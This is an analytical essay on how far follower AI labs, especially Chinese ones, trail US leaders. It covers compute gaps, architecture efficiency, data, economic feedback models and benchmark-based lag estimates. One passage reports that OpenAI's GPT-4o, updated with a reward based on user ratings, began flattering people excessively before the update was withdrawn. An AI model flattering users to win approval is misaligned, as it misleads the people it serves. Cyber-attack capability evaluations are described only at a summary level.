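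Most changes to the transformer since 2017 have saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale, including the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as new ways to represent the order of tokens. A follower with less compute therefore gets their full benefit, but each change tested saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains in the experiments, including the one from the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. A follower therefore can't multiply the savings reported for several new designs and expect to reach a factor of ten.

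This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, almost 100,000 times fewer than K3. A small error in the LSTM's measured rate of improvement with compute would change the estimate a lot. Researchers have also never worked as hard on scaling up LSTMs as they have on transformers.

The effect may also be small over the range that separates a follower from the leader today. Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more chips, gives an example with invented numbers. New methods improve compute efficiency by a factor of 3.3 in a training run of 3×10^25 operations and by a factor of 2.5 in a run of 10^25. A follower that had enough compute for only the smaller run would still get about three quarters of the gain. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would show how realistic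 the example is.

### Whether the leader adopts the design in time

Followers have made their best designs easy to copy. DeepSeek released the weights of models that use MLA, and Moonshot's papers on K3's two main changes came with code. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* concludes that all developers benefit when companies with little compute publish their ideas.

A design good enough to put a follower ahead would give it only a short lead if the leader could copy the design. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a design 12 times as efficient would have 1.2 times the leader's effective compute. It would stay ahead only until the leader had tested the design and trained a new model with it, unless the follower found another improvement in the meantime.

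Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have launched products built on Chinese open models. This doesn't prove that the leaders have copied particular architectures, since they rarely say what is in their models.

A follower with a better architecture could try to keep it secret. A closed model would hide the design fairly well until someone talked or changed jobs, but the follower would lose the users and goodwill that open models attract. Some followers may accept that loss. Epoch AI reports signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases.

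### How OpenAI used Google's transformer

The transformer is the best-known case of one company building its success on another's architecture. Google researchers described it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, which wastes much of a chip's ability to do many calculations at once. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together, so developers could train much larger models in a reasonable time.

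OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, used the transformer for its first GPT model in 2018. It later built the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, and released ChatGPT in 2022. By then it was ahead of Google in language models, even though Google had invented the transformer and had far more chips.

OpenAI, the follower, surpassed Google because it saw sooner how much a text-predicting model would improve with scale. In 2020 it put more compute into GPT-3 than Google had yet put into any language model. OpenAI didn't have a better architecture, since Google was using the same one for its own models, including BERT, which it used in its search engine. In terms of the break-even condition, the two companies' architectures were about equally efficient, and OpenAI won by concentrating its compute on one run.

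Google could recover because it had the chips, the engineers and the design. By late 2025, according to Ho and colleagues, the ten best models included some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and all ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. That gap equals four or five months of progress at the usual rate.

### Why a leader might keep an older technology

Leaders in other fields have sometimes ignored a better technology for longer. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers a model of why economic leadership passed from the Netherlands to Britain and later to the United States. In the model, producers get better at using a technology as they gain experience with it, so ordinary progress favors the leading country, which has the most experience.

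Occasionally a new technology appears that is more productive than the old one when workers are equally experienced with both, but is at first less productive than the old one in expert hands. For example, workers in the leading country might produce 100 units a day with the old technology but only 40 with the new one, so companies there have no reason to switch. In a country where wages are a third as high and few people have mastered the old technology, producing 40 units a day makes each unit 17% cheaper than the leader's. Companies there adopt the new technology, improve with practice and eventually overtake the leader.

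Brezis and colleagues give four conditions for this to happen:

- Wages are much higher in the leading country.
- The new technology looks unproductive at first to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old one.

The transformer met the last condition, but it looked productive from the start. It beat the best existing translation systems in the paper that introduced it, so Google had no reason to hold back. K3's design fails the condition about experience because it is still a transformer. A leader that adopted K3's form of attention could keep its own training data, reinforcement learning tasks and most of its engineering.

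Low wages also help less in AI than they did in cotton spinning. DeepSeek pays its junior researchers less than OpenAI does, but much of the cost of AI research is compute, which Chinese companies can't buy more cheaply. A design that met all four conditions would probably have to replace the transformer altogether and make much of the leader's experience useless.

Even then, an AI company could respond better than a country in the model. The model assumes that what one company learns soon benefits every other company in the same country but doesn't spread abroad. So no company will accept a temporary loss to gain experience, even if everyone knows the new technology will eventually outperform the old one. An AI company can keep much of what it learns to itself, so it has a reason to invest in a design that is still worse than its current one. It can also read about a foreign rival's design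 as soon as the rival publishes it.

Economists have a separate explanation for why a dominant company might innovate too little. If it earns high profits from its current product, a better product would partly replace those profits, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. Brezis and colleagues cite work by Gilbert and Newbery showing that a monopolist would still innovate first if the results of research were certain. Reinganum later showed that when the results are uncertain, the monopolist may put less effort into research than its challengers.

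This could apply to an AI leader that has built its data centers, software and customer base around one kind of model, especially if it were far ahead of everyone else. With several developers only months apart at the frontier, a leader that passed up a better design would risk losing its customers to another leader long before a follower with a tenth of its compute caught up.

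## The leader's head start in compute and data

In most of the examples so far, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Some real followers have less. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax had published figures for only nine months of that year and Zhipu for only six, so a full-year comparison might give a lower ratio. Both are also small companies, and larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can afford far more.

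Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At these rates, a follower has to triple or quadruple its own spending every year to keep the ratio of the leader's spending to its own from growing.

### The gap in chips

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these can do as much work as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. The estimate is based on satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the buildings could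 use, and on Huawei's sales figures, which indicate which chips are likely inside.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center. Horinger's capacity could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 could be 8 to 31 times larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028. But Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger's share of the record would fall from about 7% to about 3% by early 2028, despite its growth.

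Chinese developers also use data centers outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a story in the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. US export law restricts the sale of these chips but not remote access to them.

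Without foreign chips, the gap would be much larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's main problem now is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory supply will shrink to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow to 9 times. Multiplied, these imply that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei that year.

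Anthropic cites a study that found American developers would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightened its restrictions. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions and competes with the companies they would affect, but this gap is smaller than the estimates for Huawei and Nvidia.

### What a leader gains from more experiments

Both leaders and followers spend most of their research compute on experiments, so a larger budget allows more experiments as well as a larger final model. Suppose a leader has 100 units of research compute and a follower has 10, and each uses a tenth of its budget for a final run. The leader's final run takes 10 units and the follower's takes 1. Testing a new method at the size of the follower's final run also takes 1 unit, so the leader has enough compute left for 90 such tests and the follower has enough for 9.

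The leader could instead run nine trials at the full size of its own final run, while the follower would have to use its entire budget for one. This puts the follower at a serious disadvantage if a method works well in small models and poorly in large ones, or the reverse.

Anthropic argues that in this way a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". The model that Tadepalli uses gives a rough estimate of the effect. A follower with equal staff but a tenth of the research compute improves its methods at about 35% of the leader's pace. Its methods become only 1.9 times as efficient in a year when the leader's become 6 times as efficient. The leader would then have methods 3.2 times as efficient as the follower's, on top of ten times the compute.

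That calculation assumes the follower learns nothing from anyone else. Every method it copies reduces the 3.2, and if it copied all of them at once, only the original tenfold gap would remain. So how much a compute lead compounds depends on how well the leader can keep its methods secret.

### Turning the gap into months

Suppose a leader trains a model today with C operations, and a follower can afford only C/r. Methods become g times as efficient each year, and everyone gets the new methods at once. After t years, the follower's effective compute is (C/r) × g^t. The follower matches the leader's model when g^t = r, so

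t = ln r / ln g

With a tenfold compute gap and the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the lag is t = 2.30 / 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. The table gives the lag in months for other gaps and rates. The slowest rate halves the compute needed every eight months, and the fastest is the low end of MIRI's estimate for catching up.

| Compute gap (r) | Methods improve 2.8-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold |
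|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 times | 27 | 15 | 10 |
| 14 times | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| 25 times | 37 | 22 | 14 |

The leader's lead in time grows much more slowly than the compute gap. At the sixfold annual rate, each doubling of the gap adds less than five months to the lead, and even a hundredfold gap amounts to only 31 months. To lengthen the lead by one year through chip restrictions, a government would need to cut the follower's supply to a sixth.

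Anthropic thinks that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, remote use of American chips and distillation. The formula converts the 11-fold gap that Anthropic cites into a similar lead of 16 months, before allowing for any secret methods.

Several of the assumptions behind the formula are doubtful:

- *The follower's compute stays the same.* If it triples every year, the follower's effective compute grows 18-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the lag for a tenfold gap falls from 15 months to just under 10.
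- *New methods reach everyone at once.* If the follower gets each method six months late, the lag is six months longer.
- *The gap in total compute is also the gap in final runs.* A follower that puts a larger share of its budget into its final run can reduce a tenfold gap to about 4.2 times, as in the earlier comparison of OpenAI's and MiniMax's shares. That also gives a lag of just under 10 months.
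- *Methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.* If they save more in larger runs, the follower gets less benefit from them and the lag is longer.

The lag also changes over time if the two companies' compute budgets grow at different rates. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's twofold. If the leader starts with ten times as much compute, the follower takes 11 months to match the leader's first model but more than 14 months to match the one the leader trains a year later.

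### Why real lags are shorter

Most estimates of the actual lag are well below 15 months. Anthropic describes US models as "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects any new frontier capability to become widely available in less than a year, through open models small enough to run on a personal computer.

By the same formula, if the lag is seven months and methods improve sixfold a year, the leader has only 2.8 times as much effective compute as the follower. Either something made up for the rest of the tenfold gap, or the gap was never that large.

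Distillation could explain the short lag. The fourfold saving in the earlier example would leave a gap of 2.5 times, which takes about six months to close. But a follower could also have a six-month lag without distillation if it reduced the gap to 4.2 times by concentrating on its final run and tripled its compute every year. Both explanations are equally good, so a short lag is poor evidence that observation helps unless one also knows how much compute the follower used.

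The measurements may also make followers look closer than they are. A follower that trains for particular benchmarks can match the leader on those but remain behind on other work. If the leader finishes a model months before releasing it, a lag measured from the release date omits those months.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between US and Chinese developers has changed little over time, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't changed much either. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and their domestic suppliers can't expand quickly enough. It is much less certain about what will happen after that.

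### Which data a follower can get

Leaders and followers can both collect public text. A leader may clean and select it better, but has no special access to it. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that training could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. They noted that better methods also get more out of the same data, but a developer with good data that nobody else had could gain a considerable advantage. The other main sources of training data are users, suppliers of training tasks, and the developer's own models.

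*User interactions* show what people ask for, where a model fails and which answers they prefer. A follower can't see the leader's records of these interactions, though it can buy some conversations from resellers or collect its own. Releasing weights makes collecting them harder, because a developer doesn't see what people do with copies on their own computers. Serving enough users to collect a lot of data also takes chips that a follower could otherwise use for research.

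User data has helped in at least one well-known case. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on tens of thousands of prompts, many of them realistic requests from its API customers. Paid contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. People who compared the results preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But a follower could collect a similar number of prompts from a modest number of users.

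Using customers' opinions more directly has had worse results. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward based partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened an older one that kept flattery in check. Neither case shows how much a developer gains from having ten times as many users as its rival, which is what a leader's advantage would depend on.

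Followers can often buy *training tasks* later at a lower price, as in the expert-data deals that AI Proem heard about in Beijing. If such deals are common, the leader's advantage lasts about as long as its exclusive contract. Tasks that a leader builds for itself are harder to get because nobody sells them and the finished model doesn't contain them.

The leader can also generate *synthetic data* with its best models, including ones it hasn't released. It keeps the full reasoning, the failed attempts and the scores. A follower's nearest substitute is distillation. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher as saying that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. That saves money while the leader's answers are available, but leaves the follower without a pipeline to fall back on if the leader cuts off access.

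### When a lead grows and when it fades

Revenue, users and chips could also reinforce one another. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, models this for two competing economies. The title refers to a lead that keeps growing until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma tracks the differences between leader and follower in three things, each on a logarithmic scale:

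- Δx, the quality of their AI technology
- Δz, how widely they use it
- Δh, how much hardware they have to run it

A further variable, Δy, is the resulting gap in income per person. In some versions of the model, a gap in other capital also contributes to it. The three main gaps change over time as follows:

rate of change of Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

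rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is a temporary head start, which begins to fade after 3 to 24 months. The λ terms describe how each gap changes independently of the others. If λx is negative, knowledge spreads and the technology gap closes. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research and the gap widens.

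The other terms link the gaps. β determines how much wider use improves the technology, for example through user data, and ρ determines how much better technology increases use, so the two create a feedback loop. The term with τ slows the spread of AI when there isn't enough hardware, and μ determines how much of the leader's extra income goes into hardware.

If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, a lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

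λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is above 0.04, so the lead grows even though knowledge keeps spreading to the follower.

When hardware is scarce, a second loop matters more. The leader's income pays for chips, the chips allow more use, and use improves the technology, which raises income again. With λx negative, this loop makes the lead grow if

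β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The result depends heavily on μ. Sytsma's highest value, 0.1, represents spending about 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure, which would be close to a wartime effort. At that value, with λx and λh both at −0.2, the lead grows if β is above 0.2. If μ is 0.01, β would have to be above 3.8, and Sytsma doesn't consider values above 1. So the lead grows through this loop only if investment is enormous or the hardware lead fades very slowly.

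Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Of those cases, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that better AI sped up AI research. Another 80 cases came from the hardware loop and 2 from the loop between use and quality. The essay version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the median time to reach the 100-fold gap as about 10 years when λx is positive and 14.5 years otherwise.

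These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62% of the simulations, and in the model a positive λx always makes the lead grow. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations in which λx was negative, only about 5% reached the 100-fold gap. Sytsma also notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the leader's advantage would stop growing at some large size.

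Even less evidence supports the range for β. Sytsma calls the effects of use on quality "entirely without empirical precedent" and lets β vary from no effect to a dominant one. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and it describes national economies over decades. For two companies competing over months, the hardware loop is probably weaker than in the model, because a follower can raise money from investors before it has much income.

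### The falling cost of a fixed level

Any level of performance that the leader has already reached keeps getting cheaper, whether the gap widens or narrows. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of getting a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question.

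Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability, by about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, close followers help bring prices down. One reader of the article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the decline may come from investors' subsidies instead of better technology.

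These prices are for running models rather than training them, but their fall also helps followers with training by making synthetic data cheaper to generate. If prices fall 13-fold a year, synthetic data that cost a leader $100 million to generate would cost a follower less than $8 million a year later. Training costs have also fallen. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

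The leader benefits from the same improvements. OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one in the GPQA example. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because leading companies are also cutting the price of older capabilities. A follower that spends a year matching last year's best model may find the leader already selling that performance for a thirteenth of the old price.

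In the formula from Ho and colleagues, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and better methods add about 0.30 units a year for everyone. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore reaches the leader's current level after about 1.3 years. By then the leader has also gained 0.39 units without adding any compute, so the gap is unchanged.

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the gap could widen instead. The largest companies have increased their spending faster than others, and some, including Google and Amazon, design chips that their own teams can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can. A leader also gains more when a capability appears suddenly once performance passes some threshold, because the leader may be the only company that can offer that capability until costs fall.

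The value of the remaining gap depends on the task. A better model adds little to a filter that already catches most harmful messages, so a follower can compete on price. In algorithmic trading, a small speed advantage lets one trader take profits before others react, and a follower that matches last year's best system may earn nothing.

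## How far behind followers have been, and when they have overtaken

An analyst can measure a follower's lag by taking its best model's score on a test and finding when a leader's model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

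After that, the lag grew by a day every day, reaching 93 days by 3 December. The capability gap on that date was 31 points, because Anthropic had since released Fable 5.2, which scored 368. If Moonshot released nothing better for four months, the lag would climb from 64 days to about 184 and average 124, so a follower looks much closer to the leader on launch day than it does on average.

The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the launch. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Counting from October would cut the lag to between 30 and 60 days.

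A follower's score rarely matches one of the leader's exactly, so analysts often have to estimate when, between two releases, the leader reached that level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. That score was slightly above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier, which put the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Fitting smooth trend lines to the Chinese and US scores gave a lag of 6.1 months instead.

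These calculations measure past lags. A follower can take much longer to match the leader's newest model if that model was a big advance. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in about March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a range of roughly 9 to 14.

### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it put the average lag for the year so far at four months, or 8 points.

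For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date when the best model overall was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the leader's model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

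This rule is generous to followers, because a model can count as having caught up even if it scored lower in 95% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point gap also suggests a lag closer to six months, because leaders improving by 15 points a year would take a little over six months to gain 8 points.

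The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results with a formula that psychologists use to compare students who take exams of varying difficulty:

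probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI reports θ on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

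DeepSeek's own test results suggested that V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. But in its technical paper, DeepSeek estimated a lag of 3 to 6 months, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Estimates of the model's lag therefore range from two to eight months, depending on the evidence used.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on public competition mathematics problems, against 92% for Opus 4.6, and someone who needed only mathematics would have seen almost no lag. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to make V4 Pro look bad. But it gave all five fields equal weight, so cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did poorly, made up two fifths of the result.

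Other estimates cover narrower abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compare models' skill at cyberattacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning based on photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

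| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
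| October 2026 | Barry | Cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Followers seem to be further behind on longer tasks. AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on short hacking exercises. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

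Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026) that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is only one month longer than the lag CAISI had already measured for V4 Pro.

### Whether followers are catching up faster

The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models have been catching up faster and faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, because older tests become too easy for newer models and no longer separate them. It measures how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each period. The last column of the table gives that time divided by the average interval between the leaders' releases.

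| Period | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Interval between leaders' releases | Time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

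The time followers take to catch up has roughly halved with each period, but the leaders have also been releasing models more often, so followers are no closer than they were when the gap is measured in releases. The newsletter writer thezvi makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now".

The halving also depends on which model's release the lag is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, about 70% of the time they took in the reasoning period. Three periods are also very few to draw a trend from.

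Extrapolating such trends can mislead badly. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular combined score, and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this forecast very seriously. He repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. When 3 December came, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

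According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models, which are 4.4 months behind, would catch up in about 11 months.

The most recent figures, however, show Chinese models falling further behind. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported on 8 December that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the Intelligence Index. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

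Part of that change comes from the index itself. Its newest version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions, which developers can't easily train for, and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best US score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. New US models explain that increase better than the new questions do.

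### Kimi K3

Two honest assessments of the same model can differ widely, as they do for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When K3 came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been released 49 days earlier. By this index, K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind.

A week later, British and American government testers published much worse results for Kimi K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The steps ranged from simple ones, such as making the program crash, to the final step of making the browser run any code the attacker wanted. The leading US models reached the final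 step on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it on none.

K3 did complete some of the earlier steps, so its overall score of 32% was above GLM-5.2's 24%. In the simulated network attack that AISI had used before, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best US models. So K3 was well behind the leaders in this field but ahead of earlier open-weight models.

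One explanation is that Moonshot's published benchmarks made K3 look stronger than it was. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, long inputs or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot also ran every test at K3's maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests.

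The same doubt applies to tests that Moonshot didn't choose. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's selection of benchmarks, yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for their daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic has better software around the model, but mostly because benchmarks differ from real work. A developer can train its model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark without using the benchmark's questions.

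thezvi attributes much of K3's improvement to its size. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, and its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. On this view, Moonshot built a bigger model and got about the improvement one would expect. thezvi also thinks that distillation from Claude helped, but that it is nowhere near the whole explanation.

The leaders' release schedules may also have made K3 look better. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished stronger models but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. If so, K3 was close only to the models the leaders had released.

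K3 is most likely four to six months behind overall. The ECI, which covers a wider range of abilities, gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 using trend lines. thezvi's median guess is six months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher cited by thezvi, thought K3's pre-training was about eight months behind but that K3 had some other advantages. K3 appears almost level mainly on indexes that favor programming and agentic tasks, which made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

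Followers soon improved at hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. These tests differ from the Chrome test that K3 failed, so they don't prove that Moonshot fixed that weakness. But they make it less likely that Anthropic's safeguards, which keep advanced hacking out of Claude's answers, can delay followers for long.

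### Why estimates differ even without tuning

A test can make two models look close just because most people can't see the difference between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Fortune (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion, which come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%.

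On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. Many of the questions people ask are easy enough for both models to answer well, so a lead of several months in harder work might hardly affect the votes.

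In automated tests, too, whether a follower appears to have overtaken the leader depends on the type of task. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a mathematics competition, where it scored 93.1% to OpenAI's GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

All these estimates also omit the time between finishing a model and releasing it, so the true lag depends on how long each side waits:

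true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company released Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, on 9 June, 105 days later. If a follower that takes 30 days to release a finished model had matched Fable 5 five months after its release, the true lag, measured from when each developer had its model internally, would have been about seven and a half months. The February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic announced in April, so this figure may overstate the lag.

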